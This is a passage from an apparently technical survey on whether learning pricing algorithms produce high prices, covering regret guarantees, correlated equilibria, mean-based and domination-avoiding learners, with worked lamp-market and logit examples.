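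### Would sellers rather ignore their rivals?

An oblivious program is cheaper to run than one that tracks competitors, and it can lead to high prices. Its owner could also truthfully say that the program never used a competitor's price. The worry is that firms would therefore choose oblivious programs, and Wu and Zeevi examine whether they would gain from doing so.

In their model, two or more sellers face linear demand with independent noise. In every period, each seller refits its demand model to all its past data, calculates the price that would maximize its revenue in the next period, and changes that price by a small random amount as a trial. Informed sellers include their rivals' prices in their demand models and expect each rival's next price to equal its average so far.

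#### Oblivious sellers who stop testing

When sellers ignore their competitors and experiment less with prices over time, where prices end up depends on chance. Wu and Zeevi prove that average prices still settle if the experimentation declines at a suitable rate. In simulations with two sellers, most runs ended above the competitive price when both sellers reduced their experimentation at the same rate. Runs ended close to the competitive price when one seller kept experimenting much more than the other.

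The seller who tests more gets most of its data from its own independent price trials, so the rival's price changes hardly bias its estimates, and it learns to charge its best reply. The other seller varies its own price less, so its estimates generally stay biased and its regret keeps growing in proportion to time. Wu and Zeevi argue that each seller would want to test more than its rivals, which would push them all to keep testing forever.

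#### Oblivious sellers who keep testing

Prices are proven to become competitive when the trials never fade, provided the trials are large relative to the effect of the omitted prices. Prices also converged in all 18 simulated markets that tested this requirement, even though each market missed it by a factor of roughly 10 to 100.

Wu and Zeevi call the permanent cost of the trials an exploration tax. It equals a seller's own price coefficient times the variance of its trials. In the lamp market, the tax as a share of profit equals the square of the typical trial's size as a fraction of the price, so trials that typically move the price by 10 percent cost 1 percent of profit.

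#### Informed sellers

Informed sellers learn the true demand curve, so they can let their trials fade and still reach the competitive price. They avoid the permanent tax, even if some of their rivals are oblivious. Wu and Zeevi simulated each combination in a market where competitive revenue is 3.19 per period, with 200 runs of 60,000 periods:

| Seller 1 | Seller 2 | Revenue of seller 1 | Revenue of seller 2 |
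|---|---|---|---|
| Oblivious, large trials | Oblivious, large trials | 2.99 | 2.99 |
| Oblivious, smaller trials | Oblivious, smaller trials | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Oblivious | Informed | 3.09 | 3.19 |
| Oblivious | Informed, with perfect forecasts | 3.14 | 3.41 |
| Informed | Informed | 3.19 | 3.19 |

The paper treats the choice of model as a game. Each seller chooses to be oblivious or informed, and its payoff is its long-run revenue together with its regret. Being informed is the better choice whatever the rivals do, so in the only equilibrium every seller is informed and charges the competitive price.

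#### How far this answers the worry

This argument is convincing against ignoring rivals while testing prices forever, but less so against ignoring them and letting the tests fade, which is when prices can stay high. Wu and Zeevi leave that option out of the game because they expect sellers to compete to test more, but they base that expectation on regret rather than revenue. Suppose two oblivious lamp sellers have settled at 0.533, where each earns 0.171 with a regret of 0.007 per period. If one of them tests more and prices fall to about 0.40, it eliminates its regret but loses about a sixth of its profit. An owner who cared about profit would prefer to leave the program alone. Wu and Zeevi use regret because revenue depends on where rivals' prices settle, and a seller stuck below 0.40 would gain from more testing. But most of their runs with equally fading trials ended above the competitive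 price. The owners in Conjeaud's model of chosen exploration also ended up earning more than under competition.

The advantage of being informed is also small. With trials of 10 percent, it is worth about 1 percent of a lamp seller's profit, and a subscription to competitors' price data could cost more than that. Wu and Zeevi leave the cost of this information to future work. They average payoffs over an unlimited future, so even several years of high prices at the start would not affect their comparison, but an owner whose lamp sells for two years might choose differently.

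Myopic pricing probably matters most. Wu and Zeevi's informed sellers maximize the next period's revenue, so they never use what they know about a rival's price to punish the rival for cutting it. A program that looks further ahead could punish price cuts. Light and Wang note that Meylahn and den Boer, and later Loots and den Boer, have built demand-learning algorithms that keep prices high when used against a copy of themselves and compete otherwise. Owners who could choose any program might well prefer one of these.

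Looking ahead can also discourage firms from testing prices. Stern and Birge (2020) point out in *Dynamic Learning in Strategic Pricing Games* that a seller's price changes give information to its competitors. In one of their settings, this effect is strong enough that firms choose not to vary their prices or learn demand, and they can end up with a collaborative outcome instead of a competitive one.

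#### When an informed seller knows the rival's next price

Even myopic informed sellers can raise prices if their forecasts are good enough. The perfect forecasts in the table include the oblivious rival's random trials, so the informed seller charges its exact best reply in every period. In the lamp market, it would raise its price by a third of any increase by its rival, so the rival would underestimate how many sales it loses by charging more. By Wu and Zeevi's formula, the rival would settle at 0.457 and the informed seller at 0.419, both above the competitive price. The informed seller would earn 0.158, about 10 percent more than under competition.

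Wu and Zeevi treat this as an upper limit on the value of better forecasts, because a seller can't observe a rival's next trial in advance. But a shop that resets its price a minute after its rival doesn't need a forecast, because it can look up the rival's price and respond to it for the rest of the quarter-hour. Tracking rivals therefore leads to competitive prices only if sellers can't respond to each other too quickly.

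Wu and Zeevi also assume that demand is linear. Their main conclusions held in simulations where sellers estimated demand and chose their trials differently, but demand was linear in those simulations too.

### Why the proofs depend on the market

None of these designs could reach equilibrium in every game. Hart and Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no "uncoupled" learning process is guaranteed to settle at a Nash equilibrium in all games. A process is uncoupled if each player's adjustments don't depend on the other players' payoffs. Most pricing algorithms are uncoupled, since a shop seldom knows its rival's profit function.

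Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, describe later work that extends the impossibility result to players who keep richer records of the past. Their own result rules out even convergence on average for a broad class of algorithms. Some methods are exceptions. In these, players guess a strategy, check whether it seems to be an equilibrium, and guess again if it isn't. They can find an equilibrium or come close to one, but this may take exponentially long, so the methods are of little use to a shop.

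The pricing proofs avoid the impossibility result by covering only markets where sellers react weakly to each other's prices. When one lamp seller cuts its price by 0.10, the other's best reply falls by only 0.033, so disturbances die out. The demand conditions in LEGO and in Wu and Zeevi's model ensure this, and strong monotonicity plays a similar role in the work of Lin and colleagues.

With all-or-nothing demand, following the slope can fail completely. If one seller charges 0.70 and the other 0.80, the cheaper seller has every buyer and would earn more by raising its price slightly, so its slope is positive. The higher-priced seller sells nothing and still would after a small price change, so its slope is zero. Neither slope reflects the large gain the higher-priced seller would make by cutting its price below 0.70.

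Even in a suitable market, the proofs usually require every seller to adopt the method. Wu and Zeevi relax this by allowing both oblivious and informed sellers, but the two types differ only in which demand model they use. Every seller still estimates demand by least squares and maximizes the next period's revenue.

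## Prices that external regret and swap regret allow

Designs such as LEGO reach the competitive price only if every seller uses them, whereas a seller can keep its external or swap regret low whatever software its rivals run. The sellers' price history is a coarse correlated equilibrium if none of them has external regret, and a correlated equilibrium if none has swap regret. Whether buyers benefit then depends on premise 4, that all such equilibria have competitive prices. With all-or-nothing demand and equal costs, the premise is true for swap regret but false for external regret, which allows average prices of up to about three quarters of the monopoly price. In the lamp market, where demand is linear, the premise is true for both.

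The sellers who alternated between 3 and 1 were a first example of high prices without external regret. Buyers paid 2 on average, although the sellers had no costs and could have charged 1. But the example works only if sellers must choose from a short list of prices. If they could also charge 2.99, a seller who always charged 2.99 would make the sale in every odd period and earn about 1.50 per period, compared with the 1 it actually earned. When sellers can choose any price, they have to spread their prices out to avoid external regret.

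### High prices without external regret

Suppose the two shops now sell identical lamps and have no costs. One buyer arrives each period and buys from the cheaper shop if its price is at most 1. If the shops charge the same price, each is equally likely to make the sale. The competitive price is 0 and the monopoly price is 1.

Suppose also that both shops always charge the same random price $x$, which follows the distribution

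$$\Pr(x\ge y)=\frac{B}{y}\quad\text{for } B\le y\le 1.$$

The price is never below $B$, and it is exactly 1 with probability $B$. On average, buyers pay

$$\mathbb{E}[x]=B+\int_B^1\frac{B}{y}\,dy=B\left(1+\ln\frac{1}{B}\right),$$

and each seller earns half of this.

A seller who charged a fixed price $y$ instead would make the sale in at most a share $B/y$ of periods, so it would earn at most $y\times B/y=B$. A price below $B$ would always make the sale but would earn less than $B$. Neither seller has any external regret if

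$$B\le \frac{B}{2}\left(1+\ln\frac{1}{B}\right),$$

which is true when $B$ is at most $1/e$, or 0.368. The average price rises with $B$, so buyers pay most when $B=1/e$. Each seller then earns $1/e$, and buyers pay $2/e$ on average, about 0.74 of the monopoly price.

| Fixed price | Share of periods with a sale | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 100% | 0.360 |
| 0.50 | 74% | 0.368 |
| 0.75 | 49% | 0.368 |
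| 0.99 | 37% | 0.368 |
| 1.00 | 18% | 0.184 |

A higher fixed price earns more per sale but makes fewer sales, and under this distribution the two effects cancel exactly. Auction theorists therefore call it an equal-revenue distribution.

Nadav and Piliouras found in 2010 that sellers without external regret can earn substantial profits in this kind of market. *Beating the Best Nash without Regret*, by Ligett and Piliouras, contrasts this with the "Bertrand paradox", the classical result that price competition leaves sellers of identical products with no profit. *Correlated and Coarse Equilibria of Single-Item Auctions*, by Feldman, Lucier and Nisan (2016), gives the mirror image of the $1/e$ example for an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. A winning bid of 0.3 for an item worth 1 leaves the bidder with 0.7, just as a sale at a price of 0.7 leaves the seller with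 0.7 here.

### How the ceiling falls with more sellers

Feldman and colleagues also prove that two bidders can't do better than this, and their argument gives a ceiling for any number of sellers. Suppose $n$ sellers have no external regret and buyers pay $W$ on average. At least one seller earns no more than $\alpha=W/n$. If it always charged $y$, it would make the sale whenever the lowest price in the market was above $y$. It has no regret, so

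$$y\,\Pr(\text{lowest price}>y)\le\alpha.$$

This limits how often the lowest price can be high. Adding up over all values of $y$, as in the calculation of the average price above, gives

$$W\le\alpha\left(1+\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}\right).$$

Since $W=n\alpha$, it follows that $\alpha\le 1/e^{\,n-1}$ and

$$W\le \frac{n}{e^{\,n-1}}.$$

| Sellers with no external regret | Highest possible average price |
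|---|---|
| 2 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.41 |
| 4 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.09 |
| 6 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.001 |

These figures are exact, because $n$ sellers who share an equal-revenue price with $B=1/e^{\,n-1}$ reach them.

The market may also contain sellers without a regret guarantee. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, prove that the ceiling depends only on the number of sellers with no external regret, whatever the others do. If three of ten shops have no external regret, buyers pay at most 0.41 on average. They could pay that much if the other seven always charged 1 and never made a sale. If only one shop has no external regret, the ceiling is 1, which gives buyers no protection.

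Maiti and colleagues prove a looser bound for any demand that doesn't rise with price, under which the sellers' total profit also falls exponentially as the number of sellers grows. They computed the highest possible profits for four standard demand curves, and these became negligible beyond five sellers. A guarantee of no external regret therefore protects buyers weakly in markets with two or three sellers and strongly in markets with many.

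### Other kinds of demand

The example extends beyond buyers who will pay any price up to 1. Maiti and colleagues show that for any demand that doesn't rise with price, two sellers with equal costs can each earn at least $1/(4e^2)$ of the monopoly profit, or 3.4 percent, without external regret. In their calculations for constant, linear, quadratic and exponential demand, the most each seller could earn was roughly $1/e$ of the monopoly profit.

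Their proof adapts the example by replacing the price with the profit that a single seller would earn at that price. Suppose the cheaper seller sells $1-p$ units at price $p$, so the monopoly price is 0.50 and the monopoly profit is 0.25. Suppose also that both sellers always charge the same random price, which ranges from 0.10 to 0.50, averages about 0.30, and is at least $y$ with probability $0.092/(y(1-y))$. Each seller then earns 0.092 on average, which is $1/e$ of the monopoly profit, and neither could earn more by switching to a fixed price.

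The counterexample also doesn't require a seller to lose every buyer to a slightly cheaper rival. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* gives a similar one for a logit market in which every visitor buys from one of the two sellers.

#### The lamp market

The original lamp market is safer. Suppose the two sellers' prices vary from period to period, with variances $V_p$ and $V_q$ and covariance $C$, but neither seller ever charges so much that it sells nothing. If one seller replaced its changing price by its own average price, its profit per period would change by

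$$0.9\,V_p-0.6\,C.$$

The first term is the seller's gain from no longer varying its price, and the second is its loss from no longer moving its price with its rival's. With no external regret, the change can't be positive, so $0.6\,C$ must be at least $0.9\,V_p$ and, applying the same argument to the rival, at least $0.9\,V_q$. A covariance is never larger than the larger of the two variances, so both conditions can hold only if neither price varies. Two constant prices without regret are a Nash equilibrium, so both sellers charge 0.40.

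Small amounts of regret change this only slightly. If each seller's external regret is at most 0.001 per period, the average of the two sellers' prices is within 0.05 of the competitive price.

The argument holds whenever a seller's own price affects its sales more than its rival's price does. With identical products, a shared random price can be profitable because a seller that doesn't lower its price when its rival does loses the whole sale. A lamp seller would lose only some customers, too few to justify varying its price. The UCB sellers who stayed at 0.80 had high external regret, so they don't contradict this result.

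### Why swap regret rules out the example

In the $1/e$ example, a seller who charges 0.80 can infer that its rival does too. It earns 0.40 on average by splitting the sale and could earn 0.79 by charging a cent less. Its rival matches it at every other price as well, so undercutting by a cent is always more profitable. Always doing so would raise the seller's average profit from 0.368 to 0.726, so its swap regret grows by at least 0.358 per period.

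This undercutting argument also rules out every other way of keeping prices high in this market. *Correlated Equilibrium of Bertrand Competition* (Wu, 2008) showed that with linear demand and equal costs, the only correlated equilibrium is the Nash equilibrium. *Correlated equilibria in homogenous good Bertrand competition* (Jann and Schottmüller, 2014) extended this to any demand that doesn't rise with price, as long as there is a limit to how much a monopolist could earn.

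Their proof works by contradiction. Suppose that two sellers have no swap regret and that the highest price buyers ever pay is 0.80. One seller considers charging 0.60 whenever it would have charged between 0.60 and 0.80, and leaving its other prices alone. This has two effects:

- When it would have made the sale anyway, it gives up at most 0.20.
- When its rival would have made the sale at a price between 0.60 and 0.80, it now makes the sale itself and gains 0.60.

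If the two cases are equally common, the seller gains overall, which contradicts the assumption that it has no swap regret. The cases may not be equally common, but Jann and Schottmüller show that averaging any correlated equilibrium with its mirror image gives another correlated equilibrium where they are, with the same total profit. They also rule out ties at high prices, because a tied seller could nearly double its profit with a tiny price cut. The argument applies to any highest price above cost, so buyers can never pay more than cost.

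A fixed price of 0.60 would gain the same sales when prices are high but lose every sale when both sellers charge less. External regret allows high prices because it is measured only against fixed prices, which have to do well in both kinds of period.

When prices are in whole cents, the sellers still make a small profit. Maiti and colleagues show that neither seller ever charges more than two cents above cost and that, if one buyer arrives each period, each seller earns at most one cent per period on average.

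A guarantee weaker than swap regret would also be enough to keep prices competitive here. *Semicoarse Correlated Equilibria and LP-Based Guarantees for Gradient Dynamics in Normal-Form Games* (2025) defines equilibria between the coarse correlated and correlated kinds. It proves that with all-or-nothing demand and a fixed grid of prices, these equilibria contain only competitive prices. In its example with 50 price steps, the highest price still possible is one step above cost.

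#### When swap regret is small but not zero

Real algorithms only bring swap regret close to zero. Suppose each seller's swap regret is at most $r$ per period, and let $m(p)$ be the share of periods in which buyers pay more than $p$. A seller that cut all its higher prices to $p$ would make the sale in each of those periods and earn $p\,m(p)$ from them. The two sellers now share the profit from those periods, so adding up their possible gains gives

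$$2p\,m(p)-\mathbb{E}[\text{price paid};\ \text{price paid}>p]\le 2r,$$

where the second term counts only the periods in which buyers pay more than $p$. This holds for every $p$, and together these inequalities imply that buyers pay at most $2\sqrt{2r}$ on average. If $r$ is 0.00125, for example, they pay at most 0.10.

Because of the square root, proven bounds on swap regret guarantee low prices only after many periods. Suppose each seller has 100 prices and full feedback and uses Blum and Mansour's conversion of exponential weights. With the bound that Hartline gives for exponential weights, guaranteeing an average price below 0.50 would take about two million periods, or 54 years if each period lasts 15 minutes. Guaranteeing an average below 0.10 would take more than a billion periods. These are worst-case figures, and actual sellers would probably reach such prices much sooner. But vanishing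 swap regret alone doesn't let a shop promise competitive prices within the life of a product.

### When only some sellers have no swap regret

A two-seller market may not be competitive if one seller has no swap regret but the second has only no external regret. Maiti and colleagues prove this with an example in which the second seller sometimes undercuts the first by a wide margin.

The first seller draws its price $x$ from an equal-revenue distribution. The second seller tosses a coin and charges $x/2$ on heads and slightly more than $x$ on tails. The first seller makes the sale only on tails, so it earns $x/2$ on average. It could make every sale by charging slightly less than $x/2$, but it would earn no more. A price between $x/2$ and $x$ would still sell only on tails and would earn less, and a price above both of the second seller's prices would never sell. The first seller therefore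 has no swap regret.

The second seller makes the sale only after heads and earns a quarter of the average value of $x$. It would earn at most $B$ with any fixed price. If $B$ is $e^{-3}$, or 0.05, the average value of $x$ is 0.20, so the second seller earns 0.05 and has no external regret. Buyers pay about 0.15 on average. Maiti and colleagues use a much smaller $B$ to simplify the proof, which makes the average price less than 0.001, so their theorem by itself doesn't show large harm to buyers. But the proof also works for $B = e^{-3}$ if the price steps are small.

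The first seller earns 0.10 in this example, twice as much as the second, so the stronger guarantee doesn't put it at a disadvantage. The second seller has high swap regret because it would make every sale and triple its profit if it reduced all its prices by slightly more than its usual margin over $x$.

Maiti and colleagues leave open whether, for every no-swap-regret algorithm, there is some no-external-regret algorithm that would keep prices high when played against it. A rival not limited to no-regret algorithms can raise prices further by committing to a pricing policy that takes the other seller's learning into account.

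#### Two are enough in a larger market

With three or more sellers and equal costs, prices fall to cost if at least two sellers have no swap regret, even if the others have no guarantee. These sellers compete for any sale at a high price, and the others can only take sales from them or push the price down. The market price can be below cost if one of the others is willing to lose money.

Two sellers with no swap regret protect buyers better than a larger number with no external regret. In a market of ten sellers, two with no swap regret are enough to bring the price down to cost, whereas five with no external regret are needed to guarantee an average price below 0.10.

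### Unequal costs

If sellers have different costs, the competitive price can't equal every seller's cost. Suppose one shop has no costs, the other pays 0.50 for each lamp, and buyers will pay up to 1. The first shop can charge just under 0.50 and make every sale, because its rival would lose money by matching that price. Jann and Schottmüller prove that in a correlated equilibrium, buyers never pay more than the second-lowest cost, however many sellers there are. Maiti and colleagues show that with two sellers, the higher-cost one earns nothing.

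Buyers may pay less than the competitive price. A shop that pays 0.50 for each lamp loses nothing by charging 0.30 as long as its rival charges 0.29 and makes every sale. The rival can't charge more without losing sales, so neither shop has any regret.

Maiti and colleagues simulated this kind of market with two standard algorithms that have no swap regret: regret matching, and exponential weights with Blum and Mansour's conversion. Each run lasted ten million periods with full feedback, 100 price steps and constant demand. When the second seller's cost was 0.50, the first seller most often charged close to 0.50. When the second seller's cost was 1, the first seller most often charged about 0.80 instead of nearly 1. This price was higher if the second seller learned faster and lower if the first did. Having no swap regret thus limits how much buyers pay in these markets, but how far below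 that limit the price settles depends on details of the algorithms.

Two sellers can both have no external regret and still each earn a fixed share of their own monopoly profits, even if their costs differ. Maiti and colleagues prove this for a broad class of demand curves. In their construction, the seller with lower costs usually makes the sale at a price below its rival's cost. In the remaining periods, both sellers charge the same randomly drawn price, which is above both their costs. If only one seller has no swap regret, whether it is the one with lower or higher costs, prices can be high for some pairs of costs.

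### Can actual algorithms reach these prices?

Two programs that follow a shared schedule of prices can reach any coarse correlated equilibrium without external regret, as Monnot and Piliouras prove in *Limits and limitations of no-regret learning in games*.

For the $1/e$ example, the schedule could be a list of 100 prices, with 37 of them at 1.00 and the rest spread between 0.37 and 0.99 in the right proportions. Both shops cycle through the list, and each switches permanently to exponential weights if the other departs from it.

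While both shops follow the list, neither's total regret exceeds what can build up in one incomplete pass through the list, apart from small rounding errors. If one shop departs from the list, the other switches to exponential weights, which keeps its regret low from then on. Each shop's algorithm therefore has almost no external regret per period against any rival.

The switch also punishes undercutting. A shop that undercuts the list gains one sale, but its rival then competes for every later one. The two shops are colluding in Harrington's sense, so a guarantee of no external regret doesn't rule out collusion, even when it is deliberate.

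But nobody would write this program by accident. Sellers that use exponential weights draw their prices independently in each period, so their prices can move together only because of what both have learned from the past. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* shows that sellers using mean-based algorithms, a class that includes exponential weights, reach the competitive price in this market. Maiti and colleagues leave open which properties of an algorithm, apart from low external regret, determine whether prices stay high.

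### Markets where swap regret might not be enough

The results for swap regret are also specific to certain markets, because correlated equilibria can in general be very different from Nash equilibria. Monnot and Piliouras show that when every player has only two actions, correlated and coarse correlated equilibria are the same, so swap regret adds nothing to external regret. But if one player has a third action, the players can do far better in a correlated equilibrium than in any Nash equilibrium. In their example, where each player tries to minimize its cost, the total cost is about 1/3 in the best Nash equilibrium and close to zero in a correlated equilibrium. If a pricing game had this structure, sellers with no swap regret could earn much more than under competition.

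In the standard pricing models, correlated equilibria allow only prices at or next to the Nash price. According to Jann and Schottmüller, Milgrom and Roberts proved in 1990 that the Nash equilibrium is the only correlated equilibrium in a large class of markets with differentiated products. Bichler and colleagues find that with linear demand and a grid of prices, correlated equilibria contain only the prices next to the Nash price. Sellers without swap regret also reach the competitive price in logit markets.

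The condition that monopoly profit has a limit excludes markets where a monopolist could always earn more by raising its price. In such markets, Jann and Schottmüller explain, even Nash equilibria can give sellers who choose their prices at random any level of profit. The exclusion matters little in practice, since buyers eventually run out of money.

The undercutting proof assumes that a shop that cuts its price can serve every buyer its rival loses, but a shop with only three lamps left may gain little from a lower price. The proof also assumes that every buyer sees both prices, which isn't true if some visit only one shop. If either assumption fails, the Nash price may be well above cost, and other correlated equilibria might have still higher prices. Showing that swap regret keeps prices competitive in such markets would require a separate proof.

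## Learning rules that drop dominated prices

A guarantee of no external regret permits high prices, but the common algorithms that have this guarantee don't seem to produce them. In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Noam Nisan and Emmanuel Zerah tested two of these algorithms, multiplicative weights and follow-the-perturbed-leader, in the logit market where Calvano and colleagues had found high prices with Q-learning. Over a million periods with 15 possible prices, both algorithms brought prices to the competitive level, while Q-learning again kept them high. Exp3 also ended near the competitive price in the simulations by Bichler and colleagues.

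Besides having low regret, these algorithms stop charging a price once its past results are sufficiently worse than those of another price. In many markets, this is enough to make prices competitive if every seller's algorithm does it.

### Mean-based algorithms

Multiplicative weights, follow-the-perturbed-leader and Exp3 all choose prices based on the total profit each would have earned so far, which Exp3 has to estimate. All three can therefore be set up so that they almost never charge a price whose total is clearly below another's. Mark Braverman and co-authors named such algorithms "mean-based" in 2018.

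For a precise definition, let $\bar\pi_t(p)$ be the average profit that price $p$ would have earned against the rival's actual prices in all periods before $t$, including those when the seller charged something else. An algorithm is mean-based if there is a sequence $\gamma_t$ that falls to zero such that, for any two prices $p$ and $p'$,

$$\bar\pi_t(p')-\bar\pi_t(p)>\gamma_t \quad\text{implies}\quad \Pr(p_t=p)\le\gamma_t.$$

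In the two-price lamp market, charging 0.40 would have earned at least 0.048 more than charging 0.80 in every period, whatever the rival did. A seller using multiplicative weights with $\epsilon=0.1$ will therefore charge 0.80 with probability below 1 percent after about 240 periods, or two and a half days.

A seller can have no external regret and still keep charging a price that does poorly on average. The two shops that cycled through a shared list of prices had no external regret, but they charged 1.00 in 37 percent of periods. A seller who always charged 1.00 would have earned an average of only 0.184, half as much as with most other prices on the list, so a mean-based seller would have stopped charging it.

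A mean-based algorithm need not have a regret guarantee either. Fictitious play, for example, always charges the best reply to the mix of prices that the rival has charged so far. It is mean-based but, like any deterministic algorithm, it can have high external regret.

### Eliminating prices round by round

With more than two prices, the sellers reach the competitive price in several steps. One price strictly dominates another if it earns more whatever the rival charges. Iterated elimination removes all dominated prices, then any that have become dominated because the rival has fewer prices left, and repeats until no dominated prices remain.

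Suppose the lamp sellers can charge anything from 0.10 to 1.00. The best reply to 0.10 is 0.30, and the best reply to any higher price is higher still. Every price below 0.30 therefore earns less than 0.30 would, whatever the rival charges. At the other end, the best reply to 1.00 is 0.60, so prices above 0.60 do worse than 0.60 against every price the rival has left. Once both sellers stay between 0.30 and 0.60, the same reasoning applies to the smaller range:

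| Round | Lowest price left | Highest price left |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.367 | 0.467 |
| 3 | 0.389 | 0.422 |
| 4 | 0.396 | 0.407 |

Each round cuts the range to a third of its width, because a seller's best reply rises by a third of any increase in its rival's price. If prices are in whole cents, the only price left at the end is 0.40.

A seller would need to know the demand curve to do this calculation in advance, but mean-based sellers go through the same steps without knowing it. They first drop prices outside 0.30 to 0.60, which do worse than others whatever the rival charges. Each seller's history then fills with rival prices from inside that range. Once the earlier prices are a small enough share of the history, prices outside 0.367 to 0.467 also start to do worse than others, and the sellers drop those.

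The more old data the sellers have, the longer this takes, because a mean-based seller gives a price from last year as much weight as one from this morning. Suppose both sellers use fictitious play and start at 0.80. Their next three prices are 0.533, 0.489 and 0.469, and after one day they charge 0.407. But if their records begin with a year at 0.80, they cut to 0.533 at once, then need more than three years to reach 0.45 and nearly 48 years to reach 0.41.

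### Proofs for all-or-nothing and linear demand

Bichler and colleagues prove that if every player in any game with a finite number of players and actions uses a mean-based algorithm, the share of periods in which all of them play actions that survive iterated elimination approaches 100 percent. The sellers may use different mean-based algorithms and start at different times. The result holds with or without noise in their profits, as long as any noise is bounded, independent from period to period and zero on average, whereas UCB sellers needed noise to keep their prices down.

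The theorem implies competitive prices only if no other prices survive. With linear demand and identical sellers, at most the two prices on either side of the competitive price survive. This holds for any number of sellers if a seller's own price affects its sales more than its rivals' average price does.

With all-or-nothing demand, the elimination has to use combinations of prices. Take the earlier market in which one buyer arrives each period and will pay up to 3:

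| | Rival charges 1 | Rival charges 2 | Rival charges 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seller charges 1** | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| **Seller charges 2** | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **Seller charges 3** | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

Neither 1 nor 2 always earns more than 3, because charging 2 ties with charging 3 when the rival charges 1, and charging 1 earns less than charging 3 when the rival charges 3. But a seller that charged 2 nine times out of ten and 1 otherwise would average 0.05, 1 or 1.9 when the rival charges 1, 2 or 3 respectively, which is always more than charging 3 would earn. So whatever the rival has charged, either 1 or 2 has a higher average than 3, and a mean-based seller drops 3.

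The elimination stops there in this example, because 1 and 2 earn the same when the rival charges 2. In Bichler and colleagues' version, buyers purchase more at lower prices, which breaks the tie, so only the lowest price above cost survives. Because a single price is left, they can also prove that the probability of charging it in a given period approaches one over time, which is a stronger result than one about the long-run share of periods in which it is charged.

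*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* contains a similar theorem for all-or-nothing demand when buyers purchase the same amount at any price up to 1. It assumes that sellers have full feedback and use mean-based algorithms with no external regret. It also bounds how long they need to reach competitive prices. With $k$ prices and a horizon of $T$ periods, the bound is of order

$$k^{3k}\sqrt{T\log k}.$$

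With 20 prices, the first factor alone has 79 digits. It is so large because the proof removes one price at a time, starting with the highest, and allows each removal $k^3$ times as long as the one before, so that the rival's old high prices become a negligible part of the history. Real sellers should be much faster. In simulations by Bichler and colleagues, multiplicative weights with full feedback reached its final prices almost immediately in the linear market.

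The theorem doesn't cover most of the simulated Exp3 sellers. Bichler and colleagues consider the known mean-based versions of Exp3 impractical because they reduce their random exploration so slowly. In most simulations, they instead used a version that explores at a constant rate, which isn't mean-based because it never stops trying bad prices. In the lamp market, the difference should hardly matter. If a rival at 0.40 charges a random price between 0.10 and 1.00 in 1 percent of periods, its average price rises by 0.0015, and the seller's best reply rises by 0.0005.

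For linear demand there is also a second explanation, which doesn't depend on elimination. Bichler and colleagues show that this market is a "potential game", meaning that a single function tracks every seller's incentives. For the lamp sellers it is

$$\phi(p,q)=0.48(p+q)-0.9(p^2+q^2)+0.6\,pq.$$

When either seller changes its price, its profit changes by exactly as much as $\phi$ does. Sellers pursuing their own profit therefore push $\phi$ up, and $\phi$ is highest when both charge 0.40. Earlier work had shown that a form of Exp3 converges to equilibrium in potential games. Markets with all-or-nothing or logit demand don't generally have such a function.

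### High prices without external regret in a logit market

For logit demand, Bichler and colleagues have only numerical evidence that eliminating dominated prices leads to competitive prices. Nisan and Zerah prove that it does, and they also show that low external regret is not enough.

The counterexample is a market with two sellers, no costs and buyers who always buy from one of them. A seller that charges $p$ while its rival charges $q$ gets a share $1/(1+e^{p-q})$ of the buyers. The competitive price is 2, and there is no monopoly price, because the sellers never lose a customer when they raise their prices together.

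Suppose two sellers both charge 3 in seven periods out of eight and 21 in the eighth. They always split the market, so each earns 1.5 in the low-price periods and 10.5 in the eighth, an average of 2.63. Under competition each would earn 1. A seller that switched to a fixed price of about 2.8, the best price for undercutting in the low-price periods, would lose most of its profit from the eighth and average only 1.70. A seller that always charged about 18, to undercut in the eighth period, would sell almost nothing in the other seven and average 2.14. Since no fixed price would earn more than 2.63, neither seller has any external regret, although buyers pay 5.25 on average.

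The same construction works for any ordinary price above 2 if the bonus price is high enough. With an ordinary price of 100, a bonus price of 11,000 is enough. External regret therefore puts no limit on prices in this market.

These numbers also show how much the example depends on buyers having to buy. In the market where Nisan and Zerah ran their simulations, buyers could choose to buy nothing, and hardly anyone would pay such a bonus price. The theorem disproves the general claim that sellers without external regret must compete under logit demand, but it doesn't show that they could charge high prices in the simulated market.

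### Domination-avoiding algorithms

The sellers in this example make an obvious mistake. When one of them charges 21, it earns 10.5, but a price of 18 would have earned it 17.1. In the seven ordinary periods, 18 would also have earned very slightly more than 21. The seller keeps going back to 21 even though 18 would have earned more in every period.

Nisan and Zerah build their definition on mistakes of this kind. They call a price $p$ $\delta$-dominated up to time $t$ if there is another price $p'$ that would have earned strictly more in all but a share $\delta$ of the periods so far:

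$$\#\{s\le t:\ \pi(p,q_s)\ge\pi(p',q_s)\}\le\delta t.$$

An algorithm is domination-avoiding if it learns to almost never charge such prices, whatever its rivals do. Formally, for every $\epsilon>0$ there must be some $\delta>0$ such that, in the long run, the seller charges a currently $\delta$-dominated price in at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of periods.

Domination avoidance is a weaker condition than the mean-based property. A mean-based seller must drop a price with a clearly lower average, even if that price did better half the time, whereas a domination-avoiding seller only has to drop prices that have nearly always done worse.

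The weaker condition is still enough for iterated elimination, as long as each eliminated price is dominated by a single other price. Suppose a lamp seller keeps charging 0.80 in a lasting share of periods, although 0.60 earns more against every price its rival still regularly charges. The rival charges its other prices in a vanishing share of periods, so 0.60 would have earned more than 0.80 nearly all the time. This makes 0.80 $\delta$-dominated, and a domination-avoiding seller would have stopped charging it. The same argument can then be repeated to eliminate more prices, and it works in any finite game with any number of players.

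For a logit market with two identical sellers, Nisan and Zerah show that prices can be eliminated from both the top and the bottom of the range. If the highest remaining price is too far above the competitive price, the next price down earns more against every one of the rival's remaining prices. The hardest case is a rival who also charges the highest price, because the seller then has the most sales and a price cut reduces its margin on each one. If the lowest remaining price is too far below the competitive price, the next price up earns more.

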